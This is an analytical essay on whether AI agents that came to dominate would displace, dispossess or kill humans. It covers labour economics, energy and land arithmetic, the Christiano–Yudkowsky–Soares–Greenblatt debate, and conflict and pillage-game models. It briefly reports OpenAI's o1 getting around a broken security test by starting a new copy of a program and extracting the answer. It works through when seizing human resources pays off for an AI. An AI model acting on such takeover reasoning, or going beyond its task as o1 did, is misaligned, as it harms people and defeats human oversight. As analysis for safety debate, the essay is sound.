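The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, defending his post *AGI will not make labor worthless*, agrees that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work but not that they will earn enough to eat. He still thinks people are unlikely to be displaced as horses were, mainly because engines were close to *perfect substitutes* for horses. Two inputs are perfect substitutes when one replaces the other at the same rate in every task, as when an engine does the work of a hundred horses both on the road and in the field. An AI that does the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute for people, so they could specialise in economics and trade.

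The history of the tractor makes this less comforting. Tractors were poor substitutes for horses in 1915, and in 1940 most farms that had a tractor also kept animals for the jobs it did badly. Engineers worked on making tractors better at those jobs. Engines could replace horses once they were cheaper at nearly everything and factories could build as many as farmers would buy, even if their advantage was bigger at some jobs than at others. In Tabarrok's example, an economist can earn at most half of what it costs to run the AI.

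People, unlike horses, can also use new tools. There is evidence for this difference, because tractors displaced both. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers, about a quarter of the number still employed on farms. Factories and service businesses eventually hired the people who left, generally at higher wages, but no other industry had work for the horses.

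But the tractor needed a driver, and factories needed workers whose hands and eyes no machine could replace. An AI agent that can do every job can use the new tools itself. Horses had gained from a lot of technology they couldn't understand, including the railway. The outcome for both people and horses depended on whether the new machines still required their work.

Horses couldn't refuse a bad bargain, and trade theory assumes that each party can. People can resign, strike and vote. Striking puts little pressure on an employer that doesn't need workers. Voting protects people better, because voters can tax and redistribute income even if they are no longer useful to anyone, which is why Leontief thought humans would be spared the horses' fate. This protection works as long as those who control the machines obey election results, but a dominant group could, by definition, disobey them and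 withstand the consequences.

Finally, farmers controlled how many horses there were. The total on farms peaked five years before the number of working age, so farmers had cut back on foals while they were still using nearly all their adult animals. Yudkowsky's image of horses going to glue factories fits the later years of the decline better than the early ones. According to Csorba, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940, but an average of about 40% from 1948 to 1958, mostly for dog and cat food. Much of the early decline probably came from farmers not replacing animals that died.

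No owner can phase people out like this, which is clearly good for them. But it also means that if wages collapsed, the whole workforce would still be alive and need food. Demand for horses at first fell slowly enough for farmers to match it by breeding fewer.

### Would people keep paying for people?

Horses had no money, so nobody's income depended on their spending. Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and spend much of the proceeds on things that other people make or do. Albrecht bases his case against the horse analogy on this kind of spending.

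Albrecht says demand for human labour would fall to zero only if no part of any dollar spent went to a human worker, from the farm that grew the coffee to the person who cleaned the café. He also asks where buyers will spend the money they save when AI makes something cheaper. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods, and today they spend about two-thirds of it on services, where a larger share of each dollar goes to workers. He cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices, and an experiment in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by only 21%.

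Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and that at least 30% of what people spend on the rest pays for human labour. The share of spending that goes to labour is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5%. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as solid as the two numbers he chose. If people spent 5% of their money on such things and a tenth of that reached workers, the share would be 0.5%. His other point is that a small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. Workers received about 58% of US national income in 2019, so with a 4.5% share they would earn as much in total as before if the economy had grown thirteenfold.

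However, zero is too strict a test. Horses still supplied about 3% of the pulling power on American farms in 1960, and total power had more than quadrupled, so by Albrecht's definition they hadn't suffered the horse outcome. The two percentages measure different things, but a floor of a few percent would clearly still allow most of a population to become uneconomic.

The best argument against Albrecht's expectation, by his own account, came from Philip Trammell about six weeks earlier, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell begins by showing how strong the case for human services can be. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

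u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. If L stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, and prices reflect how much one more unit adds to satisfaction, the share of income people spend on human services rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

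Trammell thinks this is wrong in practice because the formula treats K as more and more of the same thing, while companies keep inventing new products. Original Coca-Cola had loyal customers and a maker that could limit supply, but its share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other drinks multiplied. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people there now spend it on newer goods such as cars and phones.

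People's time is also limited, so if the alternatives to a concert become good enough, they might not go even if the ticket is free. Trammell is arguing about labour's share of income rather than wages. On the simplest assumptions, he expects wages to rise, though he thinks they too could fall to zero.

Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once. That would be necessary for a fall to zero, but a smaller fall could still matter without it. Trammell's argument also exposes a weakness in Albrecht's historical evidence. Richer people bought more nursing, teaching and restaurant meals in a century when only people could provide them, so the trend doesn't show whether they wanted a human nurse or just good nursing. The art experiment separates the two, but only for one kind of good. Trammell's case seems stronger on labour's share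 of income, but neither argument establishes what a typical worker would earn.

Horses have had a modest recovery of the kind Albrecht hopes for. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. That is less than a fifth of the peak, and it depends on the people who have the money liking horses. If AI agents came to hold most of the wealth, demand for human services would depend on what AI agents like.

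### What horses never had

The history of working horses is a counterexample to the idea that new technology must create enough work for those it displaces. Demand for horses rose through a century of mechanisation, but their output later became worth less than their upkeep, even though total demand for the kind of work they did kept growing. One example can't show that the same will happen to people, but it does make two centuries of rising human wages weak evidence that it won't, because horses had a similar record of rising demand in 1910.

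The history of working horses provides almost no evidence about whether a stronger party would seize land that someone else held. The 93 million acres had always belonged to farmers, not horses, and the farmers only changed what they grew there. They didn't have to defeat an owner, break a law or worry about how their neighbours would react to a seizure.

A person who lives on wages alone is in something like the horse's position, except that the person can vote, while someone who owns the three acres is closer to the farmer.

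## Are the land, energy and matter that people use worth taking?

Landowners may be safe from falling wages, but a dominant group could take their land if it had a better use for it. Yudkowsky argues that economic incentives alone would protect people only if they could turn Earth's sunlight into goods that AI agents value more than anything the agents could make from the same sunlight. He thinks it would be odd if people could do this.

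Dominant AI agents might get far more energy from farmland than people do. Farming occupies about a third of the world's land, or roughly 6,000 square metres per person, a little less than a football pitch. A person gets about 100 watts of food energy from that plot, averaged over the day. If the agents covered half of it with solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, the plot would supply 120 kilowatts, assuming a typical 200 watts of sunlight per square metre averaged over day and night. That is enough to run about a hundred of today's AI chips. For the agents to gain by leaving the land to its owner, the owner would have to offer them more than the value of what those chips could produce, minus the cost of the chips and panels.

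Land is worth little to AI agents that are short of solar panels and chips, since they can put the few they have in a desert. Farmland becomes worth taking once the agents can build equipment faster than they can find empty places to put it.

### Better trading partners

Even if people were useful trading partners, an AI might replace them with better ones. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. It might prefer a machine that asks for no payment.

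Suppose a farmer sells the group goods worth 10 a year and receives 6 in return (the numbers are invented). The group gains 4, so trading beats ignoring the farmer, consistent with the theorem. Suppose also that a machine on the same farm would make goods worth 50 a year and cost 5 a year to run. The group would gain 45, so replacing the farmer would be worth an extra 41 a year. If evicting the farmer and building the machine cost less than 41 in total, the switch would pay for itself within a year.

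Cows seem to be a counterexample, since people are far more capable than cows and still keep them. Soares answers that people can't yet turn the parts of a cow into anything more useful than a cow. In a 2023 follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky adds that cows turn grass into meat, which human engineers can't do, and he credits this ability to about a billion years of natural selection. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to design things better than natural selection does, and people would then lose the kind of protection that cows have.

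This argument holds only if the farm is the best site still available. If an equally good site stood empty, the group could put the machine there and keep trading with the farmer, for a total gain of 49. A similar suggestion is that an AI would mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares replies that an indifferent AI can take resources from both, so its choice depends on whether Earth's resources are worth more than the effort of getting them.

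### How much do people use?

Yudkowsky imagines AI agents surrounding the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors that catches nearly all its light. People would need the agents to let some of it through. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at distance d, so its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

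Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give it to a stranger who asks.

The $77 covers only the light that reaches Earth. A gap in the collectors would cost more, because the Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth and people would need a clear view of all of it. If the collectors were as far out as Mercury, the gap would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across. It would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's money. Nearly all of that light would miss Earth, so the group could avoid most of the loss by catching it further out. The group could also light Earth artificially, as a commenter under *On eating the sun* suggests. If the collectors and lamps together wasted four-fifths of the energy, this would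 cost about $385.

People don't need all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts (0.8 terawatts). The table adds rough figures for farming and modern living standards.

| | Power in terawatts | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Equivalent share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 0.0005% | 0.04 cents |
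| The world economy's energy use today | 18 | 0.01% | 0.8 cents |
| The same if everyone used as much as Americans | 80 | 0.05% | 4 cents |
| Sunlight falling on farmland | 10,000 | 6% | $4 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 100% | $77 |

Farming dominates people's use of land because crops and livestock turn so little sunlight into food. Farmland receives over 10,000 times as much energy as people get from eating what it produces. A group that wanted to free the land could grow food under lamps. If 1% of the electricity became energy in food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, more than four times the energy the world economy uses now.

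People could also live on much less land. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would fit into 6.2 million square kilometres. That is about 4% of the world's land, or nearly 6% excluding ice and desert, so an estimate of "over 5%" is right only on the second measure. This area would include a good deal of farmland, since Bangladesh grows most of its own rice. But Bangladesh is warm and wet enough for farmers to harvest the same field two or three times a year. Few other places could feed people at that density, and the estimate leaves out land for mines, forests and the farms that supply a richer diet.

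The matter in people's bodies is hardly worth taking. Eight billion bodies weigh about 400 million tonnes, a tenth of the cement the world makes in a year. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", but people have much more to lose from a group that wants their land and energy than from one that wants their atoms.

### A large share now, almost nothing later

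Soares notes that plants and animals are also a store of fuel. He says from memory that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about 2 × 10^22 joules, enough to run today's world economy for 35 years. Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in 32 hours, and the Sun emits it in about 50 microseconds. So this fuel could be very valuable to a group that has only just taken over, but worthless to one that has surrounded the Sun to collect its energy.

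As a dominant group grew, what people use would likewise shrink relative to what the group had. Suppose the group and the human economy each use 18 terawatts. Taking all of the people's energy would double the group's supply. If the group later collected 1% of the Sun's output, 18 terawatts would be about one part in 200 billion of its supply.

Its energy supply would have to double about 38 times to get that far, which would take 38 years at one doubling a year, or just over three years at one a month. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI complains that almost nobody works out how long such projects would take, even for a given number of AI workers with a given ability. It knows of one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. His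 result is a reason to take short doubling times seriously, but growth in space could be much slower because it would need launches and new supply chains.

Taking people's energy at the start would save the group about one of those 38 doublings, so it would reach each later stage a month or a year sooner, depending on how fast it grows. It wouldn't end up twice as rich, because the Sun's output is fixed. For a group with long-term goals, what people hold at the start is therefore worth roughly as much as avoiding a delay of that length.

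### What would a short delay cost?

The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach of anyone setting out from Earth. Soares argues that an AI could use the energy in the biosphere to think faster, or to design and launch spacecraft sooner, and so reach some galaxies it would otherwise miss. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky calls this an initial advantage that would let the AI colonise the universe slightly earlier.

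The advantage is real but tiny. If the resources within reach would dwindle away over about ten billion years, a year's delay would lose an AI about one part in ten billion of the total, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, guesses in a comment under Soares's post that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by something like a month rather than a year, and that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Ryan Greenblatt, writing in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

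These estimates apply to patient agents. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's gain is worth today. If an AI's discount factor is 0.99 a month, a one-month delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to get by 1%, about a billion times the loss in the calculation above. It would also care more about what it could have this year, when people still hold a large share of all resources. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, because much of the reward would come too late to matter to it, and more reason to accept a deal.

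Even patient agents could lose out by delaying if they have rivals. Christiano notes that acting a few days sooner would gain almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but could give one of them a much larger share and leave less for the others. He thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

### Would slight concern for people be enough?

Since sparing people would cost a patient group so little, Christiano argues that even a very weak preference about their survival would decide what happens to them. Let c be the fraction of its eventual resources that the group gives up by sparing people. Let w be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value of having everything. The group spares them if

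w > c

With a one-month delay, c is about one in 120 billion, so even a concern w of one in a billion would be over a hundred times what is needed. If impatience or rivalry raised c to 1%, the same concern would be ten million times too small.

Christiano thinks a small w is quite plausible because people have many preferences of about this strength. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and he says most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or honour gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, but objects that Soares's arguments don't explain why it should be anywhere near that high. By the same argument, a slight preference for killing people would be enough for an AI to kill them.

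A commenter under Greenblatt's notes shows how an AI with this kind of slight concern might behave. The AI counts each person it kills as a loss of 1, and each star it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill them to get one solar system. But it values a star in human hands at only 10, so it wouldn't give people any, and they would survive with almost nothing. The commenter gives only about a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences like these.

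An AI might also have practical reasons to spare people. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He adds that people could have some value for trade and science, and that an AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed people. When sparing people takes so few resources, even a weak reason could be enough.

Soares gives a practical reason for AIs to kill people. People who have built one very powerful AI might build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Shulman replies that several highly capable AI guards per person would need little energy compared with the people themselves. This seems right if the AIs already run industry across the solar system. But just after a takeover, when the AIs have fewer machines and people have more ways to resist, guarding everyone might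 be much harder than Shulman allows.

### The answers from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky accepts much of the arithmetic. He told Bankless that an AI would need to care about people only by "a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he argues that getting an AI to care slightly is about as hard as getting it to care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only a tiny fraction of the time.

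The comparison works if engineers have to build concern for people on purpose, but less well if concern can arise by accident, as it seems to have done in humans. Some people care about whales or other people's horses, though evolution didn't select for that concern. Yudkowsky thinks it came from particular details of human evolution that AI training won't reproduce. Christiano thinks minds form preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

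Soares replied to Christiano that his post was meant to show only that an AI with no concern at all for people would kill them. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and let the originals die. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would still change it to stop animals from suffering. He says he hasn't thought much about the question because he cares far more about who controls the rest of the universe.

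Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI has a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of other preferences. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences could also distort this one, leading it to edit people to suit itself. They present these as illustrations rather than predictions, and argue that very few kinds of slight concern would lead to a future people would want.

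Most of their examples give better reasons to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. Many kinds of concern for people would also lead an AI to ask them what they want, or to notice when they hate what it is doing. Leaving them alone is a much simpler way to respect their wishes than redesigning their lives. But an AI that prefers an edited version of humanity may not think it is doing harm, and people would have no way to stop it.

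### What each side has to assume about AI motives

The argument from indifference works only if a dominant group wants more resources than it could get without touching what people use. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect this is that a company whose AI ran away to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI with many goals would keep wanting more energy if more energy could always advance even one of them a little further, and that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy.

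As evidence, Yudkowsky describes a 2024 computer security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test setup had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a way to start a new copy, and gave it a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems rewards this sort of persistence. The test is good evidence that an AI can be relentless about an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that AI agents would want unlimited energy, since o1 had no reason to go on once it had the answer.

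The pessimists must also assume that nothing in the group favours leaving existing people alone strongly enough to justify the resources it would take. This assumes a lot if the group is patient and its members bargain over what to do. Even at Christiano's highest estimate, a faction with a millionth of the group's resources would have a thousand times what it needed to let people survive. The assumption is much easier to believe if the agents are impatient or racing one another.

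Christiano and Shulman must assume the opposite, that some concern for people survives in the group and outweighs any wish to do something else with them or with Earth. They must also assume that the group acts on this concern. Greenblatt warns that human organisations are bad at pursuing goals that take few resources but have very low priority, and AI agents might likewise never get round to sparing people. He thinks that is unlikely but can't rule it out.

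Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these imply about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die and gives a 25% chance of extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. The commenter who disagreed put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%.

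Greenblatt also distinguishes between keeping people alive and preserving Earth. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the group's eventual resources, while keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take something in between. A group that cared just enough to keep people alive might therefore do so in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

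## When does taking pay better than buying?

In the farm example, the group would gain 45 a year by putting a machine on the farmer's land, compared with 4 from trading with the farmer. That is a reason to want the farm, but the group could rent it. At a rent of 20 a year, the group would still keep 25, and the farmer, who used to earn 6, would be much better off. Both camps in the debate can miss that anyone who can make much better use of a resource than its owner can usually afford to buy it. Showing that AI agents would put land to better use therefore doesn't show that they would steal it.

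Let V be what a resource is worth to the group, and P its price. Let F be the cost of the force needed to seize it, and D the value that the seizure destroys. Buying yields V − P and taking yields V − D − F, so taking is better when

F + D < P

Suppose a resource is worth 100 to the group and its owner wants 40 for it. Buying it yields 60. If seizing it destroys 20 of that value and the force costs 10, taking yields 70. If the force costs 25, taking yields only 55, and the group does better by buying.

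V cancels out, so how much the group wants the resource doesn't decide between buying and taking, as long as it wants the resource enough to pay the price. V can still matter indirectly, because owners who know their land is worth 100 to the group may demand more than 40. If they won't sell for less than 100, the group won't buy, but it will still gain by taking if force and destruction together come to less than 100.

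### What would the group have to pay?

When deciding whether to buy, the group would consider how much it must give up, which may be far less than the payment is worth to the seller. A very productive group could pay well with little effort, which strengthens the case for trade. Solar panels on half of the farmland that feeds one person would supply about 120 kilowatts. Growing that person's food under lamps would use about 10 kilowatts, and supplying energy at the rate Americans use it would take about 10 more. The group could offer the owner food and an American's energy supply for life and still keep about 100 kilowatts.

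Taking the land would save the group the other 20 kilowatts per person, minus the energy it used on force and lost to damage. For eight billion people, the saving before those losses is 160 terawatts, about nine times what the world economy uses today. The group would save this every year but might have to fight only once. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, avoiding a payment of 1 a year for ever is worth a one-off cost of about 20. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is worth about 1,000. A more patient group would mind a short delay to its expansion less, but it would also find conquest more attractive, unless it had to keep guarding what it took.

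How much a seizure destroys depends on what the group wants. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests that nations seldom invade one another partly because most of a country's value is in its infrastructure and people, and an invader needs time and effort to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the people. This protects a country whose enemies want its factories and engineers, but gives little protection against a group that wants sunlight and bare ground.

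The damage also depends on how hard people fight. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises economists for assuming that war destroys the same share of the prize however much the two sides spend on fighting. A group so strong that nobody resisted might destroy almost nothing. An owner who expected to lose might also settle for much less than 40, so the outcome would depend on bargaining. A group that wanted what people produce year after year would have a reason to take only part of it, an idea that *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies to AI.

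### Gambling on a seizure

An attempt at seizure can also fail. In the example with hamburgers and cat videos, the author claims that an AI would attack even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, though counting the day's lost trade raises that threshold to about 1 in 1,000. The author adds that the AI would accept an even lower chance if the universe lasted longer or the AI became more efficient.

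The point about efficiency is right. If the AI needs a tenth as much energy for both goods, trade saves it only a tenth as much, and an attack pays even with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success. But a longer future makes no difference if a failed attempt ends trade for good. Over a thousand days, the prize and the lost trade both grow a thousandfold, so the odds at which an attack pays stay the same. The claim that a longer future matters holds only if the AI risks a fixed amount, such as the cost of one attack.

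The AI can accept such long odds because it has so little to lose. Suppose instead that it owns ten million joules, ten times the person's supply, and would lose everything if the attempt failed. It would then need about a 91% chance of success. The long-odds argument therefore applies best to an AI with few possessions and little to fear from punishment. A rich and dominant group would need much better odds, though it would probably have them.

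### Fighting as an economic activity

The cost of force isn't fixed either, because the group would choose how much to spend on fighting and people would choose how much to spend on resisting. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer, one of the main founders of the theory of such choices, compares them to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping an opponent. In *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988), he treats production and seizure as two normal ways of earning an income. A rational party shifts effort from one to the other until a little more effort would earn the same from either.

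A *contest success function* gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of fighting efforts. The most widely used version is

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

G1 and G2 are what the two sides spend on arms, and p1 is the first side's chance of winning. In many models, p1 can equally stand for that side's share of the prize. The exponent m is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how strongly the result favours the bigger spender. If a group spends 3 and people spend 1, the group has a 75% chance of winning when m is 1, 90% when m is 2, and 63% when m is 0.5.

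*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which two sides each divide their resources between arms and production, then fight over everything they have produced. Suppose m is 1, so that each side's expected share of the goods equals its share of the arms. One side has 140 units of resources, the other has 60, and each unit not spent on arms produces one unit of goods. Both sides then spend 50 on arms. The richer side produces 90 units of goods and the poorer side 10, but because they are equally armed, each can expect half of the total, or 50.

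*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this pattern its name. The poorer side fights harder and often improves its position. In this example, it spends 83% of its resources on arms, while the richer side spends 36%. Both end up with the same amount of arms, because they are fighting over the same goods and each gives up the same output to make a unit of arms. Hirshleifer found that the richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. In the example, the even split lasts until one side has three times the other's resources. Beyond that, the poorer side spends everything on arms and still can't match the richer side's arms.

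A dominant group would probably be much further ahead than three to one. Suppose it has 1,000 units, people have 10, and m is still 1. The table shows what happens if the group's weapons are also better, unit for unit.

| Effectiveness of the group's arms | Group's spending on arms | What people end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 90 | 90 |
| 100 times people's | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 times people's | 1 | 1 |

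In the first row, people end up with nine times what they started with, because in the model they can fight over the group's whole output. If the group's weapons are 10,000 times as effective as theirs, people lose nine-tenths of what they started with. So people can take little reassurance from the paradox of power unless their weapons are at least roughly as effective as the group's.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that the more productive side gets the smaller share, which at first looks even better for people. If two sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, that side gets only a third of the output when m is 1. It gives up four times as much production as the other side for each unit of resources it puts into arms, so it arms less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why kings and knights lived better than the people who worked for them.

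By this logic, AI agents that were much better than people at production but no better at fighting could end up working for armed humans. As in trade, the outcome depends on what each side gives up, and the agents would give up more output by fighting than people would. But if the agents were also four times as good as people at fighting, they would get about 55% of the output instead of a third.

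### Can peace hold without property rights?

In the ratio version of the contest success function, disarmament can never last. If neither side had any weapons, the first to buy one would win everything, however small the weapon. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw and proposed a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' spending:

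p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

The constant k plays the same role as m. A side that spends nothing now keeps something, because a real victor gets tired and distracted, has imperfect information, and can't reach every refuge. If neither side has arms, the first unit one of them buys raises its share by about k/4. A side gains by arming only if that extra share of the prize is worth more than the unit of arms. If k is 0.04, both sides stay unarmed as long as the prize is worth no more than 100.

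One side may also give in. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on arms, while the other spends nothing and keeps 6.7% of the prize, because it would do worse if it resisted. People facing a dominant group might well make the same choice, but they would keep only what the group found too troublesome to collect. AI agents that don't get tired and have good information might collect nearly everything.

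*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) shows that two sides that can both produce and coerce won't necessarily fight, even if they deal with each other only once. Hirshleifer's second formula can illustrate why. Suppose two equally productive sides have 100 units each and would split their output of 200 evenly if neither armed. The first unit a side put into arms would gain it 50 × k units of output, but it would also lose half a unit, its share of the 1 unit no longer produced. Neither side therefore arms if k is 0.01 or less.

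Skaperdas also finds that two sides can cooperate while one dominates the other. Suppose one side in the example is four times as productive, so that total output without arms is 500, and k is 0.005. The less productive side spends about 47 on arms and takes 56% of the output. The more productive side spends nothing on arms, because it would lose more by cutting production than it would gain by resisting.

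In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer gives two conditions for rivals to keep coexisting without a government. Extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, and incomes must stay above the minimum needed for survival. Both conditions look doubtful for people facing dominant AI agents, because a small lead might quickly become a complete victory and people, unlike the agents, need food.

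### The jungle and the pillage game

Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model has no arms race, because strength is fixed and taking uses no resources. An allocation is stable if nobody wants anything that a weaker agent holds. In the earlier ten-loaf example, only the division into six, three and one is stable.

Piccione and Rubinstein need some technical assumptions about preferences to prove that there is only one stable allocation when there are several kinds of divisible goods. Houba, Luttens and Weikard relax these assumptions slightly in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (2017) and find that other allocations can be stable too. They trace this to the rule that an agent can rob only one weaker agent at a time.

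Wealth can determine who gets what in the same way strength does. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while the merchants have gold and want only houses. The richest merchant gets the first choice of house, the second richest gets the next, and so on, just as if the merchants had been ranked by strength. A group that was both the richest and the strongest might therefore end up with much the same resources whether it bought them or took them, but people would receive something in return only if it bought the resources.

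In *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*, Rubinstein and Yildiz (2022) require agents to justify the houses they hold in a shared language. The language is a set of rankings, such as who needs a house most or who arrived first. An agent can keep a house only if some ranking puts it first and it is stronger than anyone else who wants the house and could justify having it. This might protect a weak agent with a good claim, but they also give conditions under which the outcome is the same as in the ordinary jungle.

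Weak agents can join forces in the *pillage games* that the economist J. S. Jordan introduced, unlike in the jungle. In Jordan's *Pillage and property*, any coalition can rob a less powerful one without losing anything, and the robbery always succeeds. Jordan looks for a *stable set* of allocations. No coalition can force a move between allocations in the set, but from any allocation outside it, some coalition can force a move into it.

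Suppose three parties share all the wealth, and a coalition's power is its members' combined wealth. The stable set then contains three kinds of allocation:

- One party has everything.
- Two parties have half each.
- One party has half and the others have a quarter each.

The last of these can survive if the parties look ahead. The party with half the wealth could easily rob either of the others, but it would then have three-quarters and could rob the remaining party next. If that party foresees this, it helps the first victim, and together they are as strong as the attacker. Jordan describes a stable set as a balance of power that arises within the game, and proves that it always contains a finite number of allocations.

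In this game, the balance breaks down once any party has more than half of the wealth, because that party can then rob all the others together. A dominant group of AI agents that acted as a single party would have that power. People would have a better chance of keeping their property if AI agents were split into rivals, and if some of them feared being robbed after people were.

The result is different when numbers count for more than wealth. In Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, the larger coalition wins, and wealth only breaks ties. With three players, the stable outcome is for two to have half each and the third to have nothing. No player can keep everything, since the other two would take it. A coalition only has to outnumber its victims, not form a majority of all the players, so a small coalition can rob a smaller one if everyone else stays out of it. People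 might outnumber AI agents at first, but perhaps not for long if the agents can copy themselves.

Both games assume that players are equally strong apart from their wealth, which probably wouldn't be true of people and AI agents. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) drops this assumption, and there may then be no stable set, even with three players. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) constructs games in which strong players can overcome all the others except at a few allocations, where weaker players can defend themselves. These games can have many stable sets, so even someone who knew exactly how strong each player was couldn't predict which one would emerge.

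### Would an AI be afraid of its own creations?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) uses the jungle to analyse the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI meant to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Gans first shows that an AI that is stronger than everyone and always wants more takes everything. He then supposes that the AI starts with no power and has to use resources to gain it.

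Suppose people own 100 units of resources in total, spread evenly from the weakest person, at strength 0, to the strongest, at strength 1. To rob everyone weaker than y, the AI must spend c(y) units on power. It keeps going as long as robbing the next person would gain it more units than it would have to spend. If c(y) is 40y², the AI takes all 100 units, spends 40 and keeps 60. If c(y) is 80y², it stops at y = 0.625, takes 62.5 units, spends 31.25 and keeps 31.25, leaving the strongest 37.5% of people alone.

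The most original part of Gans's argument is about how an AI would gain this power. In his column *AI and the paperclip problem*, he argues that the AI would face the same control problem that humans do. He assumes that it can improve only by creating specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is power. That specialist would become stronger than its creator and take the creator's resources. A paperclip AI that understood this would never switch the specialist on, because the specialist would leave it with no paperclips. It could safely switch on a research AI, which would have no power of its own and would have the same reason not to create a power-seeking AI.

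Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI created a specialist whose goal was to hand over everything it seized, the specialist might use resources that its creator wanted for paperclips. It could never be quite sure it had enough power for the job, so it might go on accumulating more.

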